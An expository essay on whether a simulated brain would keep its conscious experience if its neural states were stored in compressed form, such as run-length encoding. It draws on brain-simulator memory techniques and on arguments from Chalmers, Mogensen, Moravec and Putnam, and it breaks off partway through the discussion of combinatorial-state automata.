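# Would a simulated brain keep its mind if its neural states were stored in compressed form?

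## What it means to store a simulated brain in compressed form

A simulated brain is a computer program that works out, step by step, what each neuron of a brain would do. The most straightforward version gives every neuron its own cell of memory. But memory is expensive and slow to read, and programmers have many ways of using less of it. One of the simplest is run-length encoding, which replaces a stretch of identical values with one value and a count. If a million neighbouring neurons are silent at some moment, the program can store a single entry meaning "silent, one million times" instead of a million zeros.

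Suppose that the program with a cell for every neuron would have conscious experiences. If a programmer changed only how the neural states are stored, would the program still have experiences, and would they be the same ones? Both versions contain the same information and produce the same behaviour, which is a reason to answer yes to both questions. But the first version uses a million separate pieces of hardware, each standing for one neuron, while the second uses a single counter for them all. Anyone who thinks that a mind depends on what its hardware is physically doing has to decide whether that difference matters. No paper seems to discuss run-length encoding for its own sake, so the answer has to draw on what philosophers have written about similar cases and on what compression does to the machine.

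### Minds, programs and storage

The idea that a program could have a mind usually rests on functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, whatever material fills that role. On a simple version of the view, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn causes wincing, complaints and a strong wish for it to stop. Neurons can play that role, and perhaps transistors can too. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) states that a detailed enough simulation of a person's brain would experience sensations and have a sense of identity, though it adopts the feasibility of the project as an axiom. The paper distinguishes programs that reproduce some measured outputs of a brain by any method from emulations, which reproduce the internal mechanisms that generate those outputs. Only an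 emulation contains simulated neurons whose storage one could compress, so the question here is about emulations.

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Memory, belief and skill are easier to describe by what they do, so a change of storage that leaves all behaviour the same would seem to preserve them. It is less clear that experience would be preserved, because the program would complain of a toothache in the same words whether or not it felt one, and no test of behaviour could reveal the difference.

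Much of the dispute depends on a third notion, implementation. A computation is an abstract set of possible states with rules for going from one to the next, and a physical system implements the computation when it actually carries it out. Philosophers disagree about what a system must do to count as carrying out a computation, and some have proposed formal conditions that a compressed program may or may not meet.

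Lossless compression allows exact recovery of the original, as when a ZIP file gives back a document. Lossy compression discards part of the original to save more space, as a JPEG does with a photograph. Run-length encoding is lossless. If a programmer instead rounded off every neuron's voltage, some neurons would fire at different moments and the simulation would drift away from the original. Linssen and Koene point out that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how a network behaves. Rounding would therefore raise an ordinary question about how accurate a copy has to be. Lossless compression raises a stranger puzzle, because it changes nothing about the simulated neurons.

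### Sixteen neurons in a row

A toy case shows how a program can run on compressed states. Take sixteen neurons in a row and write 1 for a neuron that is firing and 0 for one that is silent:

0000000011110000

Suppose a neuron fires at the next step if it or its left neighbour fires now. A program with one cell per neuron checks each of the sixteen cells and the one to its left, and produces 0000000011111000. Neuron 13 has started firing, and the other neurons are unchanged.

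Run-length encoding turns the first state into three counts, (8, 4, 4): eight silent neurons, four firing, four silent. By convention, the list starts with a silent run and then alternates. The rule for neurons becomes a rule for counts, in which every firing run gains one neuron at its right-hand end and the silent run after it loses one. So (8, 4, 4) becomes (8, 5, 3). The program changes two counts without using a cell for neuron 13 or any other neuron. The next three steps give (8, 6, 2), (8, 7, 1) and (8, 8). The firing run has then reached the end of the row, so the last silent run is gone and the state no longer changes.

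The state of each neuron can still be recovered with a decoder, a rule for working out the neurons' states from the state of the computer. To find the state of neuron 10, the decoder adds up the counts. The first eight neurons are silent and the next four fire, so neuron 10 fires. But no part of the memory stores the state of neuron 10 alone. The second counter covers neurons 9 to 12 together, and which neurons it covers depends on the first counter. If the first counter held 7, a 4 in the second would stand for neurons 8 to 11.

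The scheme saves very little space at this size. A count that can go up to 16 needs five bits, since four bits stop at 15. Three runs therefore take 15 bits, against 16 for the raw row, not counting whatever marks the end of the list. If neuron 3 fires as well, the row reads 0010000011110000 and the list grows to (2, 1, 5, 4, 4), which takes 25 bits. A row that alternated between silent and firing would need sixteen runs and 80 bits. No lossless scheme can shorten every state, because sixteen neurons have 65,536 possible states and there are only 65,535 bit strings shorter than sixteen bits (counting the empty one). Compression saves space when the states that actually occur are regular.

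The extra spike has another effect, which may matter more for the philosophical question. It moves the entry for neurons 9 to 12 from second place in the list to fourth, although nothing about those four neurons has changed. As the row keeps running, the list becomes (2, 2, 4, 5, 3), then (2, 3, 3, 6, 2), (2, 4, 2, 7, 1) and (2, 5, 1, 8). At the fifth step, the gap between the two groups of firing neurons closes, their entries merge, and the list becomes (2, 14). When each neuron has its own cell, neuron 9 keeps the same address throughout. In the compressed list, the position of its entry and which other neurons share that entry depend on what neurons elsewhere in the row are doing.

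### Four designs

A programmer can compress a simulated brain in at least four ways, and they affect the machine quite differently.

The first is *unpacked before use*. The program stores (8, 4, 4) between steps. To update, it writes out all sixteen cells, applies the ordinary rule to them and packs the result as (8, 5, 3). Every neuron therefore has its own cell for part of each step.

In the design *updated while compressed*, the program goes straight from (8, 4, 4) to (8, 5, 3), as above, without ever creating a cell for each neuron.

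A program with *reused results* keeps a record of how patterns developed. Once it has worked out that 0000000011110000 becomes 0000000011111111 after four steps, it looks up the answer the next time the pattern appears and skips the three states in between. Programmers call this memoisation, and it is what makes Hashlife, an algorithm for running Conway's Game of Life, so fast. Memoisation changes more than storage, because the program runs through the intermediate states only the first time the pattern appears.

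Last, *shared storage* applies when two brains, or two parts of one brain, are in exactly the same state. The program keeps one list of neural states, points two labels to it and updates it once for both. If neuron 3 then fires in one but not the other, the program has to make a second list and update each separately.

A real program could combine these methods freely, but a judgment about one may not apply to the others. Someone who insists on a separate physical part for each neuron might accept unpacking the states before use, since the parts exist while the work is going on, but still object to updating the states while they are compressed. Someone who thinks experience takes time and requires every moment of the process to occur should accept both of these methods but object seriously to reusing results. Shared storage raises the question of how many experiences there are, which hardly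 arises for a single brain stored once.

### How far a brain's state would shrink

Brains look like better material for compression than the toy row, because at any given millisecond most neurons are silent. Information theory puts a number on this. The entropy of a source is the smallest average number of bits into which a lossless code can squeeze it, and for a neuron that fires with probability *p* in each slice of time it is

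H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If neurons fire independently of one another, once a second on average, and the program reads them in slices of one millisecond, then *p* is 0.001. The first term is 0.00997 and the second is 0.00144, so each neuron carries about 0.0114 bits per slice, whereas the raw record uses one bit. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, compression would shrink each slice 88-fold, from 86 billion bits (nearly 11 gigabytes) to about 0.98 billion bits (some 120 megabytes).

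The result depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) puts the firing rate of cortical neurons at up to around ten spikes a second, and the neurons in one of its test networks averaged about eight. At eight spikes a second, the entropy rises to 0.067 bits and the reduction falls to about 15-fold; at ten, it is about 12-fold. Ten is an upper limit, so an average of one spike a second is not ruled out, but the 88-fold reduction is best read as the figure for a quiet brain. The assumption of independence, however, makes the formula underestimate the possible reduction, because real neurons fire in correlated patterns that a code could exploit to compress the same activity further.

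Run-length encoding gets fairly close to the limit. At one spike a second, each one-millisecond slice contains about 86 million spikes, separated by silent stretches that average a thousand neurons. Fifteen bits can record the length of almost any stretch, so a slice takes 1.3 billion bits, a 67-fold reduction. An entry for a million silent neurons would almost never occur if neurons fired independently at this rate. The longest silent stretch in the brain would be about 18,000 neurons, and the chance that a given million are all silent in the same millisecond is below one in 10⁴³⁴. An entry that long would require a whole region to fall quiet together.

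Spikes are also the easy part to store. In the toy row, the firing bit is a neuron's entire state, but any realistic model has to track more. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, run at the scale of the human brain, that uses a standard simple model called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time and sets off a spike when it crosses a threshold. Two neurons can both be silent while one is at rest and the other is just below threshold. An entry that recorded only "silent, twice" would lose this difference, which affects what each neuron does next.

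So the program has to keep the voltages as well, which run-length encoding compresses poorly. Linssen and Koene give 64 bits as the default precision for a number on a modern computer. Two neighbouring voltages form a run only if they match to the last digit, and the last digits look much like noise. In CerebroSim every neuron also receives its own random background input, so even neurons that started out alike end up with different voltages. If the voltages do not compress at all, a neuron takes 65 bits before compression, 64 for the voltage and one for the spike, and 64.0114 after it. The 88-fold saving on spikes then reduces the total by only about 1.5 per cent. Some models work with 8 bits per value or fewer, but rounding the values to reach that precision makes the compression lossy.

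This also limits the design in which the program updates the compressed form directly. The counters worked because neighbours in the row were in identical states and passed their activity only to the next neuron. A cortical neuron sends spikes to thousands of others. In CerebroSim those targets are scattered across memory, and a run of identical neurons would break up at the next step if they received different inputs.

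Synaptic strengths are an even bigger problem, if only because there are so many. *CerebroSim* has 100 trillion synapses. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (2018) gives 12 bytes as the basic memory needed for a synapse that does not learn. At that size, the whole brain's synapses would take up 1.2 petabytes, more than 100,000 times the raw spike record for one millisecond. In a living brain, the strengths are also thought to hold what the animal has learned, so we have no reason to expect long stretches of equal values. Linssen and Koene warn that if a brain scan misses some connections, the simulated person could lose memories or have distorted ones, and lossy compression of the synapses would carry the same risk.

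### What present simulators store

For practical reasons, working brain simulators long ago stopped giving every simulated element its own memory cell. They have saved far more memory on synapses than on neurons.

The first way to save computation is event-driven updating, in which the program does work only where something has happened. This usually applies to the synapses but not the neurons. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) describes this arrangement on successors to SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating neurons. The chip updates every neuron's variables, including its voltage, about once a millisecond, even if the neuron is silent, so it keeps them in fast local memory. It stores the synapses in slower external memory and fetches a neuron's outgoing synapses only when that neuron fires.

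In NEST GPU, the simulator of Golosio and colleagues, spikes travel between processors in a form that is already compressed. After a processor updates its neurons, it sends only the index numbers of the ones that fired. The simulator also represents some neurons more than once. When a neuron has targets on other graphics processors (GPUs), its full record stays in one place, and each of those GPUs creates an "image" of the neuron that receives its spikes and passes them on.

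Simulators usually store connections as a list. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes how the simulator GeNN stores the index numbers of each sending neuron's targets in a row, with matching tables for the strengths and delays. Unconnected pairs of neurons take up almost no space, but every synapse has its own entry.

Knight and Nowotny (2021), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, removed those entries too. Modellers seldom know a brain's exact wiring, so they draw the connections at random according to measured statistics. The random numbers come from a formula that always yields the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. Knight and Nowotny therefore had GeNN store the seed instead of the connections and repeat the draw whenever a neuron fired. The targets and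 strengths come out the same each time, and the program discards them once it has delivered the spike, so a synapse in such a simulation has a physical counterpart only while a spike is passing through it.

With this method, a single GPU could simulate a model of a macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 12 bytes a synapse, storing the connections alone would have taken about 290 gigabytes. NEST GPU, which does store them, needs at least eight GPUs with 64 gigabytes each for the same model. An earlier preprint under the same title, Knight and Nowotny (2020), reports that the results matched those from a supercomputer. According to *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021), a University of Sussex news item, simulating one second of brain activity took 7.7 to 8.4 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes on a rack of an IBM supercomputer in 2018. The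 item credits Eugene Izhikevich with a similar method in 2006, when computers were too slow for it to be widely used.

A later variant closely resembles run-length encoding. If each neuron connects to each other neuron with some small probability, a naive program would draw a random number for every possible pair. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes a shortcut in which the program draws the distance from one connection to the next and skips the pairs in between. Those distances are the lengths of the runs of zeros in the table of connections. The program generates them from the seed as it needs them, so it never builds the table.

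*CerebroSim*, from September 2026, applies both kinds of saving at a much larger scale. Feng and colleagues first removed the index entries for neurons that have no targets on a given processor, which cut memory use to 65.0% of the baseline. Regenerating the synapses from seeds cut it to 21.8%. They measured this on 144 of the machine's nodes, with about 0.78% of the brain's regions, so the figures for a whole brain are extrapolated. Among the four designs, regeneration is a piecemeal form of unpacking before use. The program unpacks the synapses of neurons that have just fired, so the full set of 100 trillion never has to exist at once.

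None of this seems to apply to the neurons themselves. NEST GPU, GeNN and *CerebroSim* all store separate state variables for each neuron, and the most detailed models store even more. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that tracks the voltage in many separate compartments of every neuron. There is also little need to compress neuron data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, identifies reading and writing data as the main bottleneck in large simulations, and most of that data belongs to synapses.

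Brain simulations have now reached the size of the human brain. In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time and, according to Schons, had about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a human brain has. Golosio and colleagues, who ran a test network on up to 1,024 GPUs, project that 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Feng and colleagues report running a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

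Size is a poor guide to how close anyone is to simulating a person, though. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that Nowotny himself has cautioned that a simulation as big as a brain is still not a simulation of the brain. The storage methods support his point. A seed can replace 100 trillion synapses in *CerebroSim* because the modellers drew those synapses at random and they never change, so the network does not learn and stores no one's memories. A simulated person would have synapses with particular strengths, acquired over a lifetime and still changing, which a short seed is unlikely to reproduce.

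## The view that the encoding makes no difference

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thinks that a simulated mind would survive almost any change in how a computer stores it. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) describes a person living in a simulated world, inside a machine that gives no outward sign of either. Everything that happens to this person follows from the program's rules, which relate one simulated thing to another. Those relations stay the same whether the machine runs quickly or slowly, whether it holds its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, and whether it writes its numbers in binary or Roman numerals. He adds that they also stay the same whether the data are stored "compactly or spread widely across the machine".

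He considers stopping a simulation halfway, translating its data and program for a completely different computer, and resuming it there. In his view, the inhabitant's mental life would carry on, and only people outside could tell that anything had happened. Run-length encoding, which he does not mention, would be a smaller change. A programmer who replaces 0000000011110000 with (8, 4, 4) keeps the same computer and changes only how it writes down the neurons' states.

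This is easy enough to accept for memory, belief and skill, but harder for experience. Two arguments suggest that experience would also survive compression. One is based on what the simulated person could notice, and the other on what would happen if the programmer compressed her brain a little at a time.

### What the simulated person would notice

Suppose a simulated woman is looking at a red apple. Between one step and the next, the programmer compresses her neural states without loss and lets the program run on. The argument that she still sees red goes as follows:

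1. Under a lossless encoding, every simulated neuron goes through the same states as before.
2. Those states settle everything she says, remembers and judges, including what she judges about her own experience.
3. So she will judge that the apple looks just as it did.
4. If someone's experience changes a great deal while she is attentive and thinking clearly, she can notice the change.
5. So her experience has not changed a great deal.

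The first premise holds as long as the program still computes every step. If it reuses results, it skips some steps, and she would later remember the skipped moments as clearly as the rest. Her memories alone therefore cannot show that she experienced everything she remembers.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural 2018) reports that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky asked why anyone should think that a simulated brain was lying when it claimed to be conscious. But the woman could be wrong without lying. Özkural thinks that a simulation would have experiences with the same structure as ours but a different "texture", because the underlying physical states are different, much as a digital copy of a film has the same scenes in another medium. Her memories would have the new texture too, so she would have nothing to compare it with.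 He is writing about the move from brain to computer, but compression also changes the physical states, so by his reasoning it could change the texture again. His main reason for believing in textures, though, is the theory that every physical thing has some experience. Without that theory, a change in texture is only a possibility that no report from her could rule out.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses a thought experiment to defend the claim that people can notice such changes. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Someone installs a silicon circuit beside a small part of your brain. The circuit does exactly the same job as that part, and a switch determines which of the two is in control. If the silicon produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make an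 apple look alternately red and blue to you. Yet you would notice nothing, even while paying full attention, because your brain would keep working as usual. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the experience does not change.

A programmer could run the same experiment with storage. The program could alternate every few simulated seconds between storing one region of the visual cortex as separate cells and storing it as runs. Only one region should change, because switching too much of the brain could change who is having the experience. Chalmers limits the switched part to about a tenth of the brain, since switching half of it might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice a difference from someone else's experience. The experiment also does not rule out changes too slight for anyone to detect, such as a shift to the next shade of red.

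Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this is absurd. If the front of the brain receives the same signals either way, introspection might well miss a real difference in experience. Chalmers answers in the original paper that the molecules in your neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, your qualia might be dancing now, and the fact that you notice no change would not be evidence against it. The same holds for a simulation in which every neuron has its own entry, because an ordinary computer moves data between its cache and its main memory while a program runs.

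That makes Schwitzgebel's possibility uncomfortable but does not exclude it. Someone who thinks that compressed brains feel nothing also already expects them to go on praising the redness of apples, and so will discount what they say. The argument from introspection shows that no introspective evidence could ever count against compression. Concluding that nothing has changed requires the further assumption that experience and judgment always change together.

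### Compressing the brain one region at a time

The fading-qualia argument challenges that assumption more strongly by considering intermediate cases. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers now considers this argument stronger than the one about the switch.

Chalmers defines a system's functional organization as its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the others. He holds that any two systems with the same organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. If he is wrong, a silicon copy of you with exactly your organization could feel nothing. Chalmers imagines turning you into that copy by replacing your neurons with equivalent chips, one at a time, while you watch a basketball game. If your experience vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference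 between a vivid scene and nothing, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that. If it faded instead, someone halfway through the process, whom he calls Joe, would reason as well as you do and sincerely believe that the players' shirts are bright red, but would see only a tepid pink. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational, conscious being could be so thoroughly wrong about his own experience, and he concludes that your experience would not fade.

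Chalmers considers several objections. Some people with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise he was going blind while involuntarily continuing to describe red objects. Chalmers replies that a new belief needs some process in the system to support it, and every process in Joe matches one that was there before.

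Chalmers varies what the parts are made of and does not discuss compression, so the argument about storage is an extension of his, and he might not accept it. In the sixteen-neuron row, the change would happen in stages. Compressing only the left half gives (8) followed by 11110000. Updating neuron 9 requires checking whether neuron 8 is firing, so a small converter at the border reads that one value from the count. Compressing the right half as well turns it into (0, 4, 4), since each list starts with a silent run. The two lists then join into (8, 4, 4), and the converter is no longer needed. Similarly, each of Chalmers's chips needs special connections to the neurons around it, but two neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly.

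For a whole brain, the premises are these:

1. The uncompressed simulation has experiences.
2. A programmer can turn it into the compressed one in small steps, without changing what any simulated neuron does.
3. If the compressed simulation has no experiences, they either vanish at one step or fade over many.
4. They do not vanish at one step, because a step can be as small as giving two neurons a joint entry.
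5. They do not fade, because a clear-headed person would then be badly wrong about her own experience.

It follows that the compressed simulation has experiences, but not that they are the same as the original's. If red gradually became blue across the intermediate systems, each system would still see a vivid colour and be right about how vivid it was. A defender of compression therefore also needs the switching argument to show that the apple still looks red.

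### What compression takes away

Unlike replacing a neuron with a chip, compressing a region may leave the brain with fewer parts. If the program updates the states while they are compressed, one counter replaces eight cells, or a thousand. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) lists the changes that preserve a system's pattern of interaction, including moving the system, stretching it, and replacing small parts with others that have the same function, but it does not list merging parts.

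He does discuss merging processors. In the 1995 paper he imagines tiny people taking over the work of the neurons and then gradually doubling up until one of them does everything, but written records of the state of each component remain. The later paper has a similar story about demons, and there he says that the organization survives in the slips of paper "if there is a symbol for every neuron". Run-length encoding removes those symbols. His examples show that a single processor can stand in for billions of neurons, which any simulation on an ordinary computer already requires, but not that a single record can replace the separate records of their states.

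Chalmers has also objected to an argument that relies on a series of small steps, because the steps removed structure. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it an experience of a red square. Since the square never changes, some branches of the program never run, and he deletes them one by one until the robot can only go through a fixed sequence. Bishop argues that deleting an unused branch could not weaken the experience of red. According to Bishop, Chalmers replied that the first robot responds to its input while the last one follows the same sequence whatever its input, so the series does not preserve the robot's organization.

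Compression is less damaging than Bishop's deletions, because the rule for counts works from any starting state. If neuron 3 had been firing too, the same rule would correctly have made neuron 4 fire at the next step. Each neuron still depends on its neighbour as it did before, but it no longer has its own place in the hardware. Functionalists can disagree about whether that matters, because organization might require only this pattern of dependence, or it might also require the pattern to hold between distinct physical parts.

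If distinct parts do matter, the argument has another problem. Joe's situation is strange because he mistakenly believes he sees bright red. According to Chalmers, he has that belief because his functional organization is intact. If compression damages that organization, it may also damage the belief. The program would then produce the words "bright red" without anyone holding a mistaken belief, so the situation would no longer be absurd.

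A defender of compression can partly answer this objection by choosing the order carefully. Suppose the programmer first compresses only the visual regions and leaves the regions that form judgments with a cell for every neuron. The simulated person's judgments are then as genuine as before, so if her visual experience faded, she would sincerely believe that it hadn't, and she would be wrong, just as Joe would be. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that compressing the visual regions is harmless, but much less reason to think the same about the regions that form judgments.

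### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen accepts Chalmers's claims about what rational people can notice but still thinks that a silicon copy might feel nothing. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because "brain" has no exact boundary. He compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. For a while there is no fact about whether the statue is bronze, but it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout. Similarly, at some point in the replacement there would be no fact about whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a fainter one. So no conscious person mistakes pink for red at any stage.

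Some philosophers think that every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary, and on their view one neuron would make the difference. Mogensen thinks even this is tolerable. If someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks again and again, each time with a lighter touch of the pencil, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise keep its content until whatever carries it fails. Mogensen answers Chalmers's worry about experience blinking on and off by noting that normal experience may already come in separate frames, with gaps that nobody would be there to notice.

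The order of replacement is also a problem for Mogensen. If someone replaced all the visual neurons first, Joe might be left with sounds and smells but no sights, without knowing it. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Joe then has either the complete scene or nothing, or there is no fact about which. Chalmers accepts a form of holism himself, so he cannot easily object. One reason to reject holism is the theory that activity confined to the visual areas can be conscious by itself. But such activity need not be available for report, so people could have experiences they fail to notice, which is incompatible with the fading-qualia argument.

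None of this is directly about compression. If a biological theory is right, even the uncompressed simulation has no experiences, so the first premise of the storage version of the argument is false. But someone who accepts simulated minds and distrusts compressed ones could use the same method. They might say that experience requires a great many separate parts, though no exact number, so halfway through the compression there would be no fact about whether enough parts were left.

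Anyone who insists on exactly one part for each neuron can't use the borrowed argument, because that rule has a sharp boundary and merging a single pair crosses it. The pencil comparison doesn't help either, since a brain with 86 billion parts has hardly become faint when it loses one. A looser rule avoids this problem, but under it a simulated person close to the limit would drift in and out of definite consciousness as her neural activity became more or less regular, with no change in how well she reasoned or what she said about herself. This would happen because the number of entries in a run-length code depends on what the neurons are doing. In the toy row with neuron 3 firing, it falls from five to two in five steps.

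Some functionalists, including Chalmers, doubt that there could be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen answers that evolution from single cells to humans makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Even if he is right, functionalists can reply that vagueness only explains how experience could disappear without anyone being mistaken. The fading-qualia argument is weaker than it looked, but its opponents still need a positive reason to think that experience depends on separate parts.

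### The cost of accepting every decoder

Moravec reaches this view without relying on either argument, and his reasoning has much broader implications. He says that a process encodes a simulation if it can be decoded into a form that an observer would recognise. Some decodings are extremely difficult, but he sees no natural place to draw a line, since a translation that is out of reach today may be routine later. So he accepts every decoding that is mathematically possible. But a decoding can be an enormous table that pairs each state of a process with a scene from the simulated world. With the right table, the ticks of a clock or the jostling of atoms in a rock would encode a person's entire life. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point as an objection to functionalism.

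In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) accepts every interpretation of a system that contains a self-aware observer, and he treats this as a discovery. He explains why with a story about an experimenter who builds a conscious AI in a virtual world, along with a box that translates its states into conversation. The experimenter dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that it contains a conscious being. Later, someone finds his notes and rebuilds the box, and the AI gives a long account of its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI had been there all along, because it was interpreting itself. Once he allows one such interpretation that no outsider knows about, he thinks he has to allow all the others, which he writes is "fine by me."

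Moravec thinks the encoding makes no difference because he is a Platonist, who believes that mathematical objects exist whether or not anything physical corresponds to them. On his view, a mind is a set of abstract relationships, and a computer running a simulation lets people observe that mind but does not create it. A simulated person would exist even if nobody had ever switched the computer on, so compressing the stored states does not affect whether the mind exists. Moravec also concludes that someone who simulates people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters, since the suffering exists anyway and the simulation only displays it.

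Someone can accept that the AI still had a mind while the box was lost without accepting that the clock has one. The computer went on working out the AI's life while the box was missing, and a new box built from the old notes could decode the result. With the clock, whoever writes the table has to work out the whole life first, so the mind would exist only in the table.

Another reason most functionalists want a stricter rule is that they hope to explain why brains have minds and rocks do not, and a computation that every rock carries out cannot explain that. Chalmers therefore requires that a system would also have gone through the right changes from other starting states, which rules out a clock with a table that covers only one life. He also requires each component of the computation to correspond to an independent element of the system, and he suggests that each element should naturally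 have its own region of the hardware. The compressed row meets the first requirement, but neuron 10 has no region of its own.

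## The view that each neuron needs its own physical part

A compressed row of neurons goes through the right changes from every starting state. The main reason to also require that each neuron have its own region of hardware is that, if a program's components can be anything at all, a clock with a dial attached implements any finite program that takes no input, including a simulation of a brain.

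### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam first made the argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, and Chalmers (1996) reconstructs it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The argument concerns the finite-state automaton (FSA), an abstract machine whose total state is a single label without parts. To describe an FSA that takes no input, one lists its labels and which label follows each. The toy row fits this description if each of its 65,536 possible states gets its own label. If 0000000011110000 is labeled A and the four states that follow it are labeled B, C, D and E, then A leads to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to itself, because the row has stopped changing by then.

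According to Putnam, a rock followed from 12:00 to 12:05 is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock are always acting on it. A can therefore stand for all the physical states the rock goes through in the first minute, B for those in the second, and so on up to E. The rock then goes from A to E in the same order as the row. If a machine returns to an earlier label, that label covers more than one minute. Putnam's own example alternates between two labels for seven minutes, so one label covers the odd minutes and the other the even ones. The same method works for any ordinary object and any FSA without input, so if running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds.

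Chalmers objects that Putnam ignores what would have happened in other circumstances, not that these groups of physical states are unnatural. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support the second objection. A gust of wind at 12:02, for example, might have put the rock in a state outside the table. The table also covers only five of the row's 65,536 states, and it assigns no rock state to the one in which neuron 3 is firing too. Putnam has matched only a single run of the machine, but an implementation has to get every transition right: if the system were in a state that stands for P, however it got there, it would go on to one that stands for Q. Tim Maudlin has questioned whether such unused possibilities could matter to conscious experience. The philosopher Paul Schweizer still defends Putnam's simpler standard, but *Computation in Context* (2024) reports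 that it is widely held to be untenable.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his stricter requirement is also easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whichever state someone puts it. When the dial is at 1, let the first five ticks of the clock stand for A, B, C, D and E, and let all later ticks stand for E. When the dial is at 2, let the ticks stand for the row's history if neuron 3 also fires at the start. We can add dial settings in the same way until every possible state of the row matches at least one combination of clock and dial states, which takes at most 65,536 settings.

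From each of these readings, the next tick leads to a reading that stands for the correct next state. The clock must never run out of states, since its last reading would have no successor, but Chalmers thinks that many physical systems contain such a clock. He therefore accepts that the clock and dial implement the FSA. He concludes that an FSA without input is too simple to describe a mind, because it contains only sequences of states that never branch, though they can join, and that end in loops.

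Allowing inputs does not help much. A machine with inputs can branch, so a system needs more than a clock to implement it. But Chalmers shows that a dial and a complete record of past inputs are enough, provided that the system already gives the right outputs. For example, a machine that answers 0 to every number would, with a dial and a record of its inputs, also implement a program that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. By the same reasoning, any two people disposed to behave alike would have the same mental states if each carried a dial and a video camera. Functionalism would then be almost the same as behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than dispositions to behave.

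### Dividing the state into components

Chalmers traces the problem to the single label. A brain consists of billions of parts that respond to one another, and one label for the whole brain hides all of that. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of components. Each component can take a finite number of values, and it has its own rule for how its next value depends on the current list and the input. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets three conditions:

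1. Its internal state divides into components s¹, s², …, sⁿ, each of which corresponds to a distinct physical region of the system.
2. A mapping takes the physical states of each component to values of the matching component of the CSA, and similar mappings cover the inputs and outputs.
3. For every transition of the CSA from a state [S¹, …, Sⁿ] and an input [I¹, …, Iᵏ] to a new state and an output, if the system is in a state and receives an input that map to the first pair, this causes it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the second.

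The toy row is a CSA with sixteen components, each either 0 or 1, and no inputs or outputs. When a component depends on only a few others, Chalmers allows one to check just those. Neuron 1 depends only on itself, so it gives two conditionals to check. Each of the other fifteen neurons depends on itself and its left neighbour, so it gives four, for a total of 62.

One clock and one dial can't meet these conditions because they don't have sixteen regions. Sixteen clocks and dials, one pair for each neuron, also fail. Suppose every pair represents a silent neuron, and someone turns the ninth dial to a setting that represents neuron 9 firing. Neuron 10 should fire at the next step, but turning the ninth dial doesn't affect the tenth clock and dial, so they still represent a silent neuron.

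Chalmers did find one kind of fake that passes. If every region records the previous values of all the regions, each possible history leaves a unique mark in every region, and a table can assign each mark the right meaning. But every region must then grow at each step by a factor equal to the number of components. If each of 86 billion regions started as a single atom, by the eighth step each would need more atoms than there are in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Chalmers would prefer to exclude such a system even as a logical possibility, and he suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, though he leaves the details open. A program that updates run lengths would meet this requirement, since it applies the same short rule to every run.

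### Why the regions have to be separate

Suppose that one dropped the demand for distinct regions and let a component be any way of sorting the system's total states into groups. Chalmers proves that the conditions for implementing a CSA would then be no stricter than those for an FSA:

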